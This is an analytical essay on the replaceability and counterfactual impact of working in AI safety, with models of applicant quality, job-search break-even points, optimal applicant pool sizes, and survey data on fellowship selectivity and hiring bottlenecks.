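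How long that takes matters for AI safety. In a podcast interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd imagined a start-up with fifty employees that could eventually have a thousand. It might hire every good candidate for years before it reached its limit, and most people would have changed jobs by then. Kuhn could therefore be right about the next three years even if Christiano is right about the next twenty. Someone who expects transformative AI soon should care mainly about the next three.

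Pay often has little to do with how many people an AI safety organisation hires. A charity with a grant for three researchers will employ three, whether four or forty good people apply, so the formula gives zero new jobs for that year. A strong applicant can still have an impact by doing the work better, but the formula leaves this out because it treats all workers as equally able. Ann, for example, adds 3 units of good even though there are two posts with or without her.

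The two methods can be combined. Suppose that if Cal loses out, there is a 50 per cent chance that a funder notices he is a good candidate without a job and pays for a new post, in which he would do 3 units of good. This adds 1.5 units to Ann's expected impact, bringing it to 4.5. The new post is worth less than hers because funders have presumably already paid for the best projects. Todd made the same point about medicine, where one more doctor in a country with about 100,000 does much less good than the average doctor. An extra person may not add less than the average member in a team of three, because a fourth person can let everyone specialise.

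### When the other candidates want the same thing

Many of the people who compete for a job at an AI safety organisation want to reduce the risk from AI and will look for another way to do so if they are turned down, whereas people who compete for a surgeon's job mostly want to be surgeons. The impact of the person hired at an AI safety organisation therefore depends on how committed the runner-up is to reducing that risk.

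Ann's impact depends on what Ben would do if she took the research post. If he went into advertising, Cal would do the policy work whether or not Ann accepted, so her impact would be only 2 units. If Ben took the policy post, her impact would be 3, as before. If he started his own project worth 7 units and left the policy post to Cal, her impact would be 9. Most of the gain in that last case would come from Ben's project, which Ann might never hear about.

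*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes such a chain across three charities. A software developer takes a job at the first charity. The runner-up then joins a second charity in place of a less skilled candidate, who joins a third in place of someone barely qualified. All three charities gain, even though the first developer may have been only slightly better than the runner-up.

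The same post describes jobs that nobody else would do. A machine learning expert who is willing to work for a government or a small charity may fill a post that would have stayed empty. An official who already has a security clearance may be the only person available in an emergency. Unpopular jobs are another example, but according to the post, readers should first find out why a job is unpopular, because the work may damage their health and the rest of their career.

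Todd told Koehler that the effects of replacement partly balance out, so taking a job does some extra good whether or not someone else would have done it. If someone else would certainly have done the job, taking it frees that person to do other good work. If nobody else would have done it, all the good done in the job is additional.

Koehler replied that this depends on there being other good work to do. If the world has only a hundred really useful posts and a hundred and one people able to fill them, somebody ends up without one. Todd agreed that people are more replaceable in that situation, but pointed out that the person left over can still donate. In Ann's case, that person would be Cal. If he takes an ordinary job and donates a tenth of his salary, he does some good, but probably much less than he would have done in the policy post.

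Support jobs are easy to overrate for a related reason. In its article on counterfactuals, 80,000 Hours suggests that an assistant who saves a researcher 10 per cent of her time has 10 per cent as much impact as the researcher. This treats the assistant's direct output as if it were counterfactual impact. A commenter on the post about shared values made a similar suggestion, and the reply was that a research assistant has no counterfactual impact if somebody else would have done the job equally well. That slightly understates the assistant's impact, because the person who would have taken the job might help a different researcher instead.

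Shared aims can also make it sensible to take a job that someone else would do better. Suppose Ben does 6 units of good in a policy post but would do 9 in a vacant research post. Ann would do only 5 in the policy post and can't do research. If she takes over from Ben and he moves to the research post, the total rises from 6 to 14, even though the policy work gets slightly worse. This works only if Ben moves, so she should talk to him first.

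Without that kind of conversation, reasoning about replaceability can mislead a whole group of candidates at once. Suppose three people are qualified for a post and each knows about the other two. If each independently has a one in two chance of leaving it to the others, there is a one in eight chance that nobody applies. The more candidates hold back because they expect someone else to apply, the less likely it is that anyone will. This is a particular risk in a field where many people read the same career advice.

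Colleagues with the same aims still have different ideas. The post on shared values gives the example of an official on a pandemic strategy team who suggests that the strategy should also cover laboratory leaks and bioterrorism. The rest of the team might agree at once, even though none of them had thought of it. The author adds that people who have worked in a policy area for some time can often argue for a new piece of work and then do it themselves. In such cases there may have been no other candidate, because the job didn't exist until they proposed it.

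### How much attention replaceability deserves

Todd advises people to think mainly about three other things: whether the organisation does valuable work, whether they fit the job well, and whether it builds career capital. He told Koehler that replaceability might cut someone's impact by about half, but that the other uncertainties in a career choice are much larger. It is also hard to tell which way replaceability changes the answer in a particular case, whereas more career capital is plainly better than less. And someone who fits a job unusually well is more likely to be better than the next candidate, so considering fit already accounts for some of the effect of replaceability.

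This advice is weak because an average of one half can hide large differences between jobs. Suppose one job has a direct output of 10 units, of which 80 per cent would happen anyway, and another has an output of 6, of which only 10 per cent would. A person would add 2 units in the first job and 5.4 in the second. If she looked only at the quality of the organisation and her own fit, she could easily choose the first. Good fit doesn't protect her from this mistake, because the runner-up may fit the job just as well.

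Todd is probably right about the early stages of a career decision. If the organisations a student might work for differ tenfold in how much good they do, a twofold difference in replaceability will seldom change their ranking. At that stage she also has no idea who the other candidates will be, so she can only guess how replaceable she is, and a bad guess can seriously mislead her. Someone who believes that 90 per cent of her work would happen anyway, when the true figure is 30 per cent, underestimates her impact sevenfold. The people Todd apologised to may have made this kind of mistake.

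Replaceability matters more once someone has two offers from good organisations. The organisations may differ in value by only 20 or 30 per cent, so replaceability could be the largest remaining difference. It is also easier to estimate at this stage, because the employer has met the other candidates. Todd himself suggests asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. An employer may flatter someone they want to recruit, so it is better to ask for facts, such as whether there is a second choice and how long the post has been open.

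Ruth could use the answers to correct her original comparison, in which an AI safety job added 2 units of good a year and her donations added 3. She should take the job if doing so would lead the next candidate and anyone further down the chain to do more than 1 extra unit of good in total. She should probably accept if the runner-up would go to another safety team that is struggling to hire, but keep her present job and donate if the runner-up would go back to a bank.

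## The gap between the person hired and the next candidate

Once Ruth has an offer, she can ask the employer about the runner-up. Before she applies, she may know only how many people want the job, which tells her little by itself. A hundred applicants might include twenty who would do the job about equally well, or one who would do it twice as well as anyone else. Which is more likely depends on how ability varies among applicants.

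### How far the best applicant leads

Suppose for now that the employer always picks the best applicant. Let M(N) be the expected quality of the best of N people who come at random from the same population. Now remove one of them at random. In N − 1 cases out of N, the best applicant is still there and the employer loses nothing. In the remaining case the employer has to fall back on the second best. The average loss is therefore 1/N of the gap between the top two, so

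gap = N × [M(N) − M(N − 1)].

This holds for any distribution of ability. The size of the gap, however, varies a great deal from one distribution to another.

In an exponential distribution, weak candidates are common and very good ones are rare, but nobody is far ahead of everyone else. Picture N light bulbs whose lifetimes follow this distribution, with an average of μ. An old bulb is no likelier to fail in the next hour than a new one. With N bulbs burning, the first therefore fails after μ/N on average, the next after a further μ/(N − 1), and the last bulb outlasts the one before it by μ. Adding up the steps gives

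M(N) = μ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

Among 100 applicants, the best is on average 5.19 times as good as the average applicant, and the second best is 4.19 times as good. If the best applicant refused the job and the employer hired the second best, the employer would lose 19 per cent of the best applicant's output.

A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which a few extreme cases make up much of the total. The Fréchet distribution is a convenient example. Its shape parameter, α, sets how quickly extreme values become rare. When α is 2, people who are twice as good are about a quarter as common, at least near the top. The best of N applicants has an expected quality of M(N) = μ × N^(1/α), and the gap formula gives almost exactly M(N)/α. With 100 applicants and α still at 2, the best is expected to be 10 times as good as the average and the second best only 5 times, so an employer who has to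 hire the second best gets half the output.

Height roughly follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. M(N) has no simple formula here, but numerical calculation puts the best of 100 applicants 2.51 standard deviations above the average and the second best 2.15. If one standard deviation is a quarter of the average person's output, this gap of 0.36 standard deviations is about 5.5 per cent of the hire's output.

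| Applicants | Exponential: gap as a share of the hire's output | Fréchet with shape 2: gap as a share of the hire's output | Normal: gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 51% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 19% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 50% | about 0.29 |

80,000 Hours used a spreadsheet to simulate applicant pools of different sizes, with ability following either a normal distribution or a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of ability is normal. The gap levelled off at around 0.3 standard deviations under the normal distribution, but kept growing with the number of applicants under the log-normal one. A bigger pool contains more people who might come close to the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain somebody exceptional, and the second effect was stronger in this simulation. A larger pool can therefore make the person hired harder to replace.

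The strength of that effect depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of ability. 80,000 Hours found that the gap stayed about the same at any pool size when σ was 0.4. At that value, someone one standard deviation above the median produces about 1.5 times as much as the median person.

These figures are for a single post. If an employer hires ten people at once and the best of them declines, the eleventh-best applicant gets a job. If quality is exponentially distributed, the tenth-best applicant is ahead of the eleventh by only a tenth of μ, although the ten hires are ahead of the eleventh by μ on average. One organisation told 80,000 Hours that its candidates were so similar that it struggled to choose between them. It was filling ten posts, so it was comparing people in the part of the ranking where candidates are close in quality.

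### How well employers can tell who is best

Employers make mistakes in judging candidates, which reduces the expected gap. Suppose ability is normally distributed and the employer's assessment correlates with later performance at ρ. Someone who scores z standard deviations above average will then perform, on average, only ρ × z standard deviations above average. With 100 applicants and a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer's expected lead over the runner-up is 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 if the assessment were perfect. The runner-up would perform better about 44 per cent of the time.

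Psychologists have estimated these correlations for most common hiring methods. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that earlier reviews overestimated them. Employees vary less in ability than applicants because employers have already filtered them, and this lowers the correlation researchers observe. Earlier reviewers had corrected for this filtering in studies that hardly needed the correction. For work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, the estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.33.

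The table applies their revised figures to a pool of 100 applicants with normally distributed ability.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | Hire's expected lead over the average applicant, in standard deviations | Expected lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
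| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Combining several methods helps. Sackett and colleagues tried every combination of five common methods and got an average correlation of 0.47. Results also vary between workplaces. For structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, they expect a correlation below 0.18 in about one setting in ten.

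An employer who relies on unstructured interviews would gain about 0.14 standard deviations by attracting 1,000 applicants instead of 100. It would gain about 0.58 by keeping the 100 applicants and switching to structured interviews. An AI safety organisation should therefore check that it can recognise a good applicant before paying for more advertising. Better assessment also raises the hire's counterfactual impact, because the person chosen is more likely to be better than the runner-up.

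If ability is log-normal, imperfect assessment has the same effect as a smaller σ. When the assessment has a correlation of 0.5 with log ability, a bigger pool widens the expected gap only if σ is above about 0.8, compared with 0.4 under perfect assessment. The gaps also shrank when 80,000 Hours added errors to its simulation by multiplying each applicant's true productivity by a random factor, usually between 0.4 and 2.2.

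### When an unpaid search breaks even

An applicant who would be far better than the runner-up still has to get the job. Dan MacKinlay's 2025 model of this gamble, which he later revised, uses the example of a senior software engineer, much like Ruth, who considers taking up to six months off work to look for a job in AI safety.

Suppose that searching costs her c dollars a year in lost income and other losses, that she makes m applications a year, and that each succeeds with probability p. A successful application improves her situation by S dollars a year, counting both her pay and the good she does. If she discounts the future at a rate r, the improvement is worth S/r in total. A year of searching then brings an expected gain of m × p × S/r and costs c. The two are equal when

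p* = c × r / (m × S).

Suppose c = $50,000, m = 24, S = $22,000 and r = 1/3, which assumes the improvement has a one in three chance of ending each year and so lasts three years on average. The break-even chance p* is then about 3.2 per cent per application. Over six months she would make 12 applications and, at p*, have about a 32 per cent chance of getting a job, so a search can be worth attempting even if it fails about two times out of three.

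How long she is prepared to search affects how much she could win or lose, but it doesn't change p*, because every extra month has the same expected gain and the same cost. Six fruitless months would cost her $25,000, and MacKinlay points out that she could instead donate that money to AI safety organisations and be sure of doing some good.

The result is very sensitive to S, which is a small difference between two large numbers. In MacKinlay's example, the engineer gives up $78,000 a year in pay and donations for as long as she holds the new job. If the good she does there is worth $100,000 a year, S is $22,000. If it is worth $90,000, S falls to $12,000 and she needs about an even chance of success within six months. If it is worth less than $78,000, the search isn't justified however likely it is to succeed.

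Ruth can lower the threshold by keeping her job while she applies. An earlier estimate valued her time at about $1,000 per application. With the same S and r, she breaks even at a 1.5 per cent chance of success, about half the chance someone who has resigned would need.

### The best number of applicants for the field

MacKinlay next asks how many people should try. Suppose the field fills K jobs a year from N applicants who each have the same chance. One more applicant has about a K/N chance of getting a job. If she gets one, she produces on average g more a year than the person she displaces. Her application therefore adds about g × K/N a year to the field's expected output.

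It also adds one failed search, because the number of jobs hasn't changed. The newcomer's lost pay matters to her, but the field loses only the good she would have done while she was searching. In MacKinlay's example this is $18,000 a year in donations, or about $8,300 for a six-month search after discounting. At a rate of one third, that is equivalent to $2,760 for each year that a successful hire's contribution lasts. The best pool is the one for which

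g × K/N = $2,760.

If quality is exponentially distributed with mean μ, the average gap g equals μ, for the same reason that the last light bulb in a set to burn out outlasts the second-last by μ on average. Suppose there are 24 jobs a year and the average applicant would do $30,000 worth of good a year in one. The best size for the applicant pool is then about 260 people. The 24 who get jobs would do about $100,000 worth of good each, because employers choose the best applicants. One more applicant would have a 9 per cent chance of getting a job and would, on average, cost the field more than she added.

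A Fréchet distribution with shape 2 and the same average raises the best pool size to about 890 applicants, because one of the extra applicants might be exceptional. MacKinlay's own heavy-tailed example gives about 11,600, mainly because its average applicant is much better.

If the exponential and Fréchet cases are equally likely, the best pool size lies between the sizes that are best for each case. Averaging the value of one more applicant across both cases gives a pool of about 450 applicants.

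### What a successful applicant adds

MacKinlay then calculates a successful applicant's counterfactual impact by dividing the value of one more applicant by that applicant's chance of being hired, which gives g.

Under an exponential distribution, the gap g stays at μ however many people apply. A bigger pool produces better hires, but the best of the rejected candidates are better by the same amount. In the example with 260 applicants, each hire does about $100,000 worth of good a year, of which only $30,000 is counterfactual. MacKinlay's engineer would give up $78,000 a year to take such a job. MacKinlay concludes that with light tails, where extreme ability is rare, she should keep her current job and donate.

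If output follows a Fréchet distribution with shape α, the gap g is about 1/α of the average hire's output, and it grows with the number of applicants. When α is 2, quadrupling the number of applicants doubles each hire's counterfactual impact. Being hired from a larger pool is stronger evidence that someone is exceptional, and the output of the people she displaces doesn't rise as much as hers.

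But her chance of success falls faster than g rises. When the pool quadruples, g doubles and her chance falls to a quarter, so the expected value of applying halves. Someone deciding whether to apply to a very competitive employer therefore can't take the competition as a good sign, as she could if she already had an offer.

This calculation counts only the person who loses the job to her. If that person then does useful work elsewhere, the displacement chain adds to the total.

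### What the model leaves out

In the model, employers know exactly how good each applicant would be. If errors in assessment halved the hires' average advantage, the best pool in the exponential example would shrink from 260 to 130. MacKinlay also leaves out the effort of reading applications, reasoning that overwhelmed employers stop reading. But an employer who stops after the first 100 of 1,000 applications gets no benefit from the other 900, which conflicts with the assumption that employers know how good every applicant would be.

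Treating applications as independent makes a long search look safer than it is, as MacKinlay acknowledges. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the engineer is the kind of candidate employers want. Each application has a 14 per cent chance of success if she is, and a 0.5 per cent chance if she isn't. Her average chance per application is still 3.2 per cent, but her chance of getting a job within 12 applications is only about 21 per cent, compared with 32 per cent if the applications were independent.

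Like Ruth, she should also learn from early rejections, but the basic formula leaves this out. After five rejections, her chance on the next application would be about 2 per cent, which is below the break-even level, so she should go back to work.

People also know something about their own rank before they apply. If a published project or a good trial task shows that someone is in the top tenth of a pool of 100, and the employer chooses perfectly, that person has a 10 per cent chance of getting the job instead of 1 per cent. Someone in the bottom half has no chance, so their application adds nothing. A field could therefore have too many applicants on average and still benefit if particular people applied.

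The model also assumes a fixed number of jobs. MacKinlay excludes founders of organisations, who may create several posts instead of competing for one. He also suggests that some engineers could do a lot of good by getting their current employer to take AI safety seriously, which doesn't require a vacancy.

### How unequal research output is

Whether the field needs 260 applicants or several thousand depends heavily on the top of the performance distribution. Researchers have looked for heavy tails in many occupations. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd recommend asking what share of the total comes from the top 1 per cent, because calling a distribution heavy-tailed doesn't specify how heavy the tail is.

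| What researchers measured | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Market value of companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | More than 80% |
| World income in 2005 | 21% |
| Citations of scientists with long careers | About 7% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Output in jobs such as cooking | 3.7% |

The last figure is probably too high. It comes from a normal distribution, in which the top 1 per cent of workers can produce 3.7 per cent of output only if the standard deviation is about as large as the average. One worker in six would then have negative output. Daniel and Todd also warn that they did not check all their spreadsheets carefully.

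The figures for scientists are the closest match to AI safety research. If citations and papers are both log-normally distributed, σ is about 0.85 for citations and 0.58 for papers. With 100 applicants and perfect selection, the gap between the hire and the runner-up would be about 30 per cent of the hire's output in citations and 20 per cent in papers. If the assessment has a correlation of only 0.5 with the logarithm of output, the gaps fall to about 15 and 10 per cent. All of these are well below the 50 per cent gap that a Fréchet distribution with shape 2 gives.

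They also cast doubt on some career advice. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) suggests that someone in a field such as research could multiply her expected output several times by moving from the 80th percentile of ability to the 90th or 95th. With σ at 0.85, moving to the 90th would multiply it by about 1.5, and moving to the 95th by about 2. That is still a good reason to choose work that suits you, but a weaker one than the article suggests.

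Research grants show a similar spread. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026), Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis compared three models of the upper end of award totals for 1,323 American computer scientists funded by the National Science Foundation. A log-normal distribution fitted best. They could reject a power law, whose upper tail resembles that of the Fréchet, but could not quite reject a geometric distribution, the whole-number version of the exponential. The main examples in MacKinlay's model are the exponential and the Fréchet, so the best evidence on computer scientists points to a distribution between the two.

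Statisticians often have trouble telling heavy-tailed distributions apart, because these distributions differ most at the extremes, where people are so rare that few samples include any. In *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* (2017), Spain, Credé and colleagues argued against a well-known claim that job performance in general follows a power law.

Citations and sales can also exaggerate differences in ability. Daniel and Todd mention in *How much does performance differ between people* that the top 1 per cent of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median bestselling author. In the forum discussion of the review, a reader thought the top author and their marketing team were probably only slightly better than the rest, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. The reader added that researchers cite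 papers that others already cite.

Luck matters even more for hiring, where the gain from a bigger pool of candidates depends on how unequal their predicted performance is. A lottery has extremely unequal results, but nobody can predict the winner, so an employer choosing among ticket holders would gain nothing from a bigger pool. The best evidence that people can predict exceptional performance comes from science. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict how much mathematicians later publish. 80,000 Hours also cites research in which scientists' early work predicted their lifetime publications, even after allowing for luck.

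Large differences between workers are also plausible in complex jobs. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the task 82 per cent of the time, while someone who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete it only 36 per cent of the time. An evaluation of a dangerous AI model may be like this, since one mistake in the test environment can spoil the result. But a colleague who checks the work may catch the mistake, which narrows the difference between the two workers.

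After their review, Daniel and Todd were slightly less confident that very heavy tails are common in predicted performance. Their best guess, which they call debatable, is still that such tails are widespread in complex work whose results can grow without much limit.

None of this measures the tail for AI safety jobs. A paper can get thousands of citations without reducing any risk, while a private warning to an AI company might matter a great deal without ever being cited. Many jobs in the field are in operations, management or policy, where nobody has a comparable count of output. Applicants also aren't a random sample. 80,000 Hours points out that people who would be bad at a job seldom apply for it, and the most talented may want something more senior, which would make the applicants more alike. But Daniel and Todd found that output was often more unequal in groups that had already passed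 a demanding selection.

Research on hiring methods doesn't show how much better the person hired is than the next candidate. Its correlations are with job performance in general, mostly among people already in work, and they average over everyone from the weakest to the strongest. A test with a correlation of 0.4 could be useless for telling the best candidate from the tenth best, or unusually good at it. An AI safety organisation could learn more by keeping its applicants' scores and comparing them with how its hires perform later, but it wouldn't see how the people it rejected, including the runner-up, would have performed.

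### Whether there are too many applicants

MacKinlay concludes that AI safety may already have more applicants than it should. Career advisers and employers decide how widely to recruit, but unsuccessful applicants bear the losses from their failed searches. An adviser who counts applications or career changes has little reason to notice those losses. In his revised version, MacKinlay is more cautious and says mainly that nobody has the data to tell whether the present number of applicants does harm.

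He also claims that the incentives produce far too many applicants when tails are heavy. In his revised example, the best pool size is about 11,600 applicants, but people keep joining until there are more than 178,000. He says this happens because one more application costs the engineer only $690, in his discounted terms, while her failure costs the field $18,000.

That comparison sets the cost of a single application against a full year of lost donations. Over the same six months, the engineer gives up $25,000 and the field loses $9,000. The figure of 178,000 has a related problem, because MacKinlay uses the chance of getting any of the 24 jobs as the chance that each application succeeds. Someone who applies 12 times in six months then has about 12 times the chance she should have, and employers would have to hire 288 people to fill 24 posts. If each application has a twelfth of that chance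 and everything else in his example stays the same, people stop joining at about 760, which is far too few applicants for the field.

His worry can still be right for other people. Too many people apply when

(yearly gain the applicant expects) / (yearly cost to her) > g / (yearly cost to the field).

For MacKinlay's engineer, the left side is 22,000/50,000, or 0.44. In the exponential example the right side is 30,000/18,000, or 1.7, so people like her apply too little. A graduate, by contrast, might live on $20,000 a year while she searches for a job that would raise her pay by $10,000. She credits herself with all $100,000 of the job's yearly impact, although only $30,000 is counterfactual. If she would otherwise have done $10,000 worth of useful work a year, the left side is 5.5 and the right side is 3, so too many people like her will apply.

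This makes the size of the pool less important than what applicants believe. If the graduate counted only the $30,000 of work that nobody else would have done, the left side would fall to 2 and she would no longer apply too readily. MacKinlay's proposals would help with this. He wants employers to publish how many people reach each stage of hiring and to tell applicants roughly where they ranked. Advisers would record how likely they thought each person was to get a job, and later check how often they were right. He also suggests that employers pause applications once they have received a certain number.

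The case for wide recruiting is strongest where applying takes little time and ability is very unequal. If ability follows an exponential distribution, going from 100 to 1,000 applicants makes the expected hire 44 per cent better. If it follows a Fréchet distribution of shape 2, the expected hire is about three times as good. If a first application takes an hour, 900 more applications take less than half a year of one person's working time. That is a small amount of time to spend on finding a hire who may stay for years, provided the employer can recognise her.

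Wide recruiting may also reach people who wouldn't otherwise apply. 80,000 Hours has often found that the best candidates needed strong encouragement, because they were busy or underrated themselves. If so, the last hundred applicants could be better than the first hundred, though the model assumes the two groups are equally good on average. But the first applicants could also be better, because people who suit a job well may notice the advertisement sooner. An employer could check by recording how each applicant heard about the job and comparing scores across those sources.

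A job advertisement can help the field and still harm someone who resigns because of it. Recruiters can avoid much of this harm by making the first stage short, rejecting people quickly and telling them not to leave a job before they have an offer. An outsider with a 2 per cent chance of being hired may then be right to apply, but probably not if applying means giving up six months' income.

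## How hard AI safety organisations find it to hire

In the hiring model, someone always gets the job, but many employers in AI safety say they can't fill their posts. One organisation received 670 applications for a special projects role. Others get hundreds of applicants but leave posts open for months because, they say, almost none are suitable. The counterfactual impact of the people these employers hire depends heavily on whether the employers are right.

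### Hundreds of applicants, few candidates

After talking to about 30 leaders in the field, Kairos and Constellation reported in April 2026 that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. They found that other posts often attract hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five who are strongly committed to the mission, know AI safety well and are generally competent.

Three ordinary requirements can shrink a pool this much. Suppose 500 people apply, and 20 per cent are committed, 10 per cent know the field and 25 per cent are competent enough. If these qualities are independent, 500 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 people have all three. Without the knowledge requirement, the employer would have 25 candidates. But most people who know the field are probably also committed to it. If all of them were, 12.5 applicants would meet all three requirements, and dropping the knowledge requirement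 would only double that number.

The shortage therefore depends partly on how fast newcomers can learn, which people disagree about. In the comments on the post, someone who does similar work at a think tank thought a good programme manager could pick up a new subject in two or three weeks. One of the writers replied that it can take months and often fails. He argued that programme managers in a small organisation make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers tend to get them wrong. Large organisations can offer narrower jobs in which this matters less.

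Suppose an employer can either hire an outsider today, who needs three months to learn the field, or wait six months for someone who already knows it. If the outsider turns out to be unsuitable, the employer finds out after six months and then has to wait another six for a replacement. An employer who wants the most months of useful work over the next year or more should hire the outsider if she has at least a two in three chance of being suitable. If the employer expects only nine months before transformative AI, a one in two chance is enough. A bad hire can also do damage and take up colleagues' time, which raises both thresholds. Still, employers who think time is short should be more willing than others to hire an outsider.

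### How selective the fellowships are

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which takes the figure from its author's unpublished research. MATS has published better figures for its summer 2026 programme in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned analysis that follows everyone who applied.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
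|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people mentors ranked went on a waiting list. Mentors therefore wanted at least three people for every two places, and probably more, because a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten applicants. If someone turns down an offer from MATS, the place is very unlikely to stay empty.

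The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports a similar acceptance rate, with 240 applications for 14 places, or 5.8 per cent. MATS accepts a larger share of applicants than many other programmes, although it is one of the best known, perhaps because its application takes a lot of work and puts off casual applicants. yeedrag's *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records 22 hours spent on an unsuccessful application, 13 of them on questions for particular mentors.

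yeedrag also advises polishing the general MATS application because other fellowships ask similar questions. This means that the same people appear in several applicant pools. Someone with an independent 3 per cent chance at each of six programmes has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least one place. The chances aren't really independent, since a strong applicant may get three offers and a weak one none, but a 3 per cent acceptance rate clearly doesn't mean that the field turns away 97 people out of every 100.

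Estimates of growth in applications to MATS differ widely. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications for the five cohorts up to summer 2026, so the last cohort had less than double the applications of the first. The twentyfold figure may start from a very small early round, or count each application to a mentor separately.

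It is also unclear whether standards have risen. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* makes that claim in its title, but mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Ratings could have stayed steady even if fellows improved, because mentors may expect more from each new group.

Kairos and Constellation expect about 20 research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the same range, probably from the same estimate. The total includes large part-time programmes such as SPAR, which accepted about 300 people in one round. If the 1,100 jobs that McAleese counted grew by 21 per cent a year, the field would add about 230 jobs, or one for every ten fellows. This ratio overstates the competition, because some people complete two fellowships, many are still students, and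 staff departures also create vacancies. Even so, the number of trained juniors is probably growing faster than the number of jobs for them.

Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. They may have too few good applicants, or they may have trouble recognising the good ones, since staff can spend very little time on each application when a programme receives thousands.

MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in how mentors later rated the people it accepted in three cohorts. A coding test predicted who would get in but not how well they would do. The test may still be useful for screening, because MATS has ratings only for the people it accepted. But the results suggest that a programme with empty places could accept a few more people from just below its cut-off without much loss of quality.

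Some of those people may give up on the field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* calls them "near misses" and suggests that programmes refer them directly to one another, but says organisations probably don't trust each other's judgement enough to accept such referrals. Almost half of the rejection letters it analysed recommended BlueDot, which is little help to someone who has already taken BlueDot's courses.

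### Too few people to supervise

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS to find out what employers need. They came from non-profits, companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders, and he spoke to them mostly about technical work. He summarises his impressions without counting how many people held each view, and his conclusions about policy jobs come from only a few interviews.

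The main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each of them can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even when the organisation has money for more staff. Employers therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute immediately, and turn away juniors who might have become good with a year's help.

Suppose a senior researcher could supervise three juniors who would otherwise find no work in the field. She does 5 units of good a year in her remaining time, and each junior does 4, so hiring her adds 5 + 3 × 4 = 17 units a year. Another junior could join this team only by displacing one of the three, so hiring him may add only the difference between his work and that of the junior he displaces. Such an employer can reject dozens of capable juniors and still badly need senior researchers.

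The lack of supervisors also changes how employers choose. MATS found that they relied most on having worked with someone, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that people he already knew were much easier to assess than strangers. Favouring known candidates is a sensible way to avoid a serious hiring mistake, but it also means that a rejection is often a poor measure of a stranger's ability, because the employer never had good evidence of it.

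Fellowships help by letting researchers watch someone work for months. Some people MATS interviewed still thought three months was too short to tell who could work independently and who needed close supervision to do well. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them test four or five times as many people but produce less research. The explanation is plausible, but MATS runs fellowships, so it has an interest in finding that employers value them.

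Some large organisations had enough supervisors to take on more people, but internal rules on staff numbers prevented it. At the leading AI companies, jobs building safety measures into products mostly go to engineers who already work there, because they know the company's systems. A safety team at such a company may therefore have urgent work and a strong outside candidate but no post to offer.

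Automation seems to be raising the standard for new staff. Interviewees told Teichman that experienced engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors did, because they could see when a model had designed a program badly and correct it. Juniors often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, and expected people who can choose good problems, judge results and direct AI systems to become more valuable.

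These are predictions by a small group, and MATS had not formally checked how well its similar report from 2024 held up. AI has since improved faster than many forecasters expected, so the change may come sooner than the interviewees thought. The change could also worsen the shortage of supervisors. Juniors usually become senior by doing the routine work that AI is taking over, so a field that stops hiring them will eventually have fewer people able to supervise.

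Ruth benefits from the higher standard, but nobody in the field has worked with her yet. Her planned research project would help most if employers trust her mentor's judgement.

### Experienced people who can't get in

In 2026, two people trying to move into AI safety interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to do the same, as well as 7 leaders and recruiters in the field. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare. Most said they had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and events, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs.

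Their accounts suggest that some employers fail to recognise useful experience. Eight interviews included cases where experienced candidates met interviewers who were still learning how to assess their kind of work. Three organisations admitted difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. Several recruiters described using questions about candidates' values that in practice tested whether they had attended the right events and knew the right vocabulary. Someone with twenty years in public health could fail these questions despite caring a great deal about AI risk.

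One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Several candidates found this strange in a field whose funders often take risks on untested projects.

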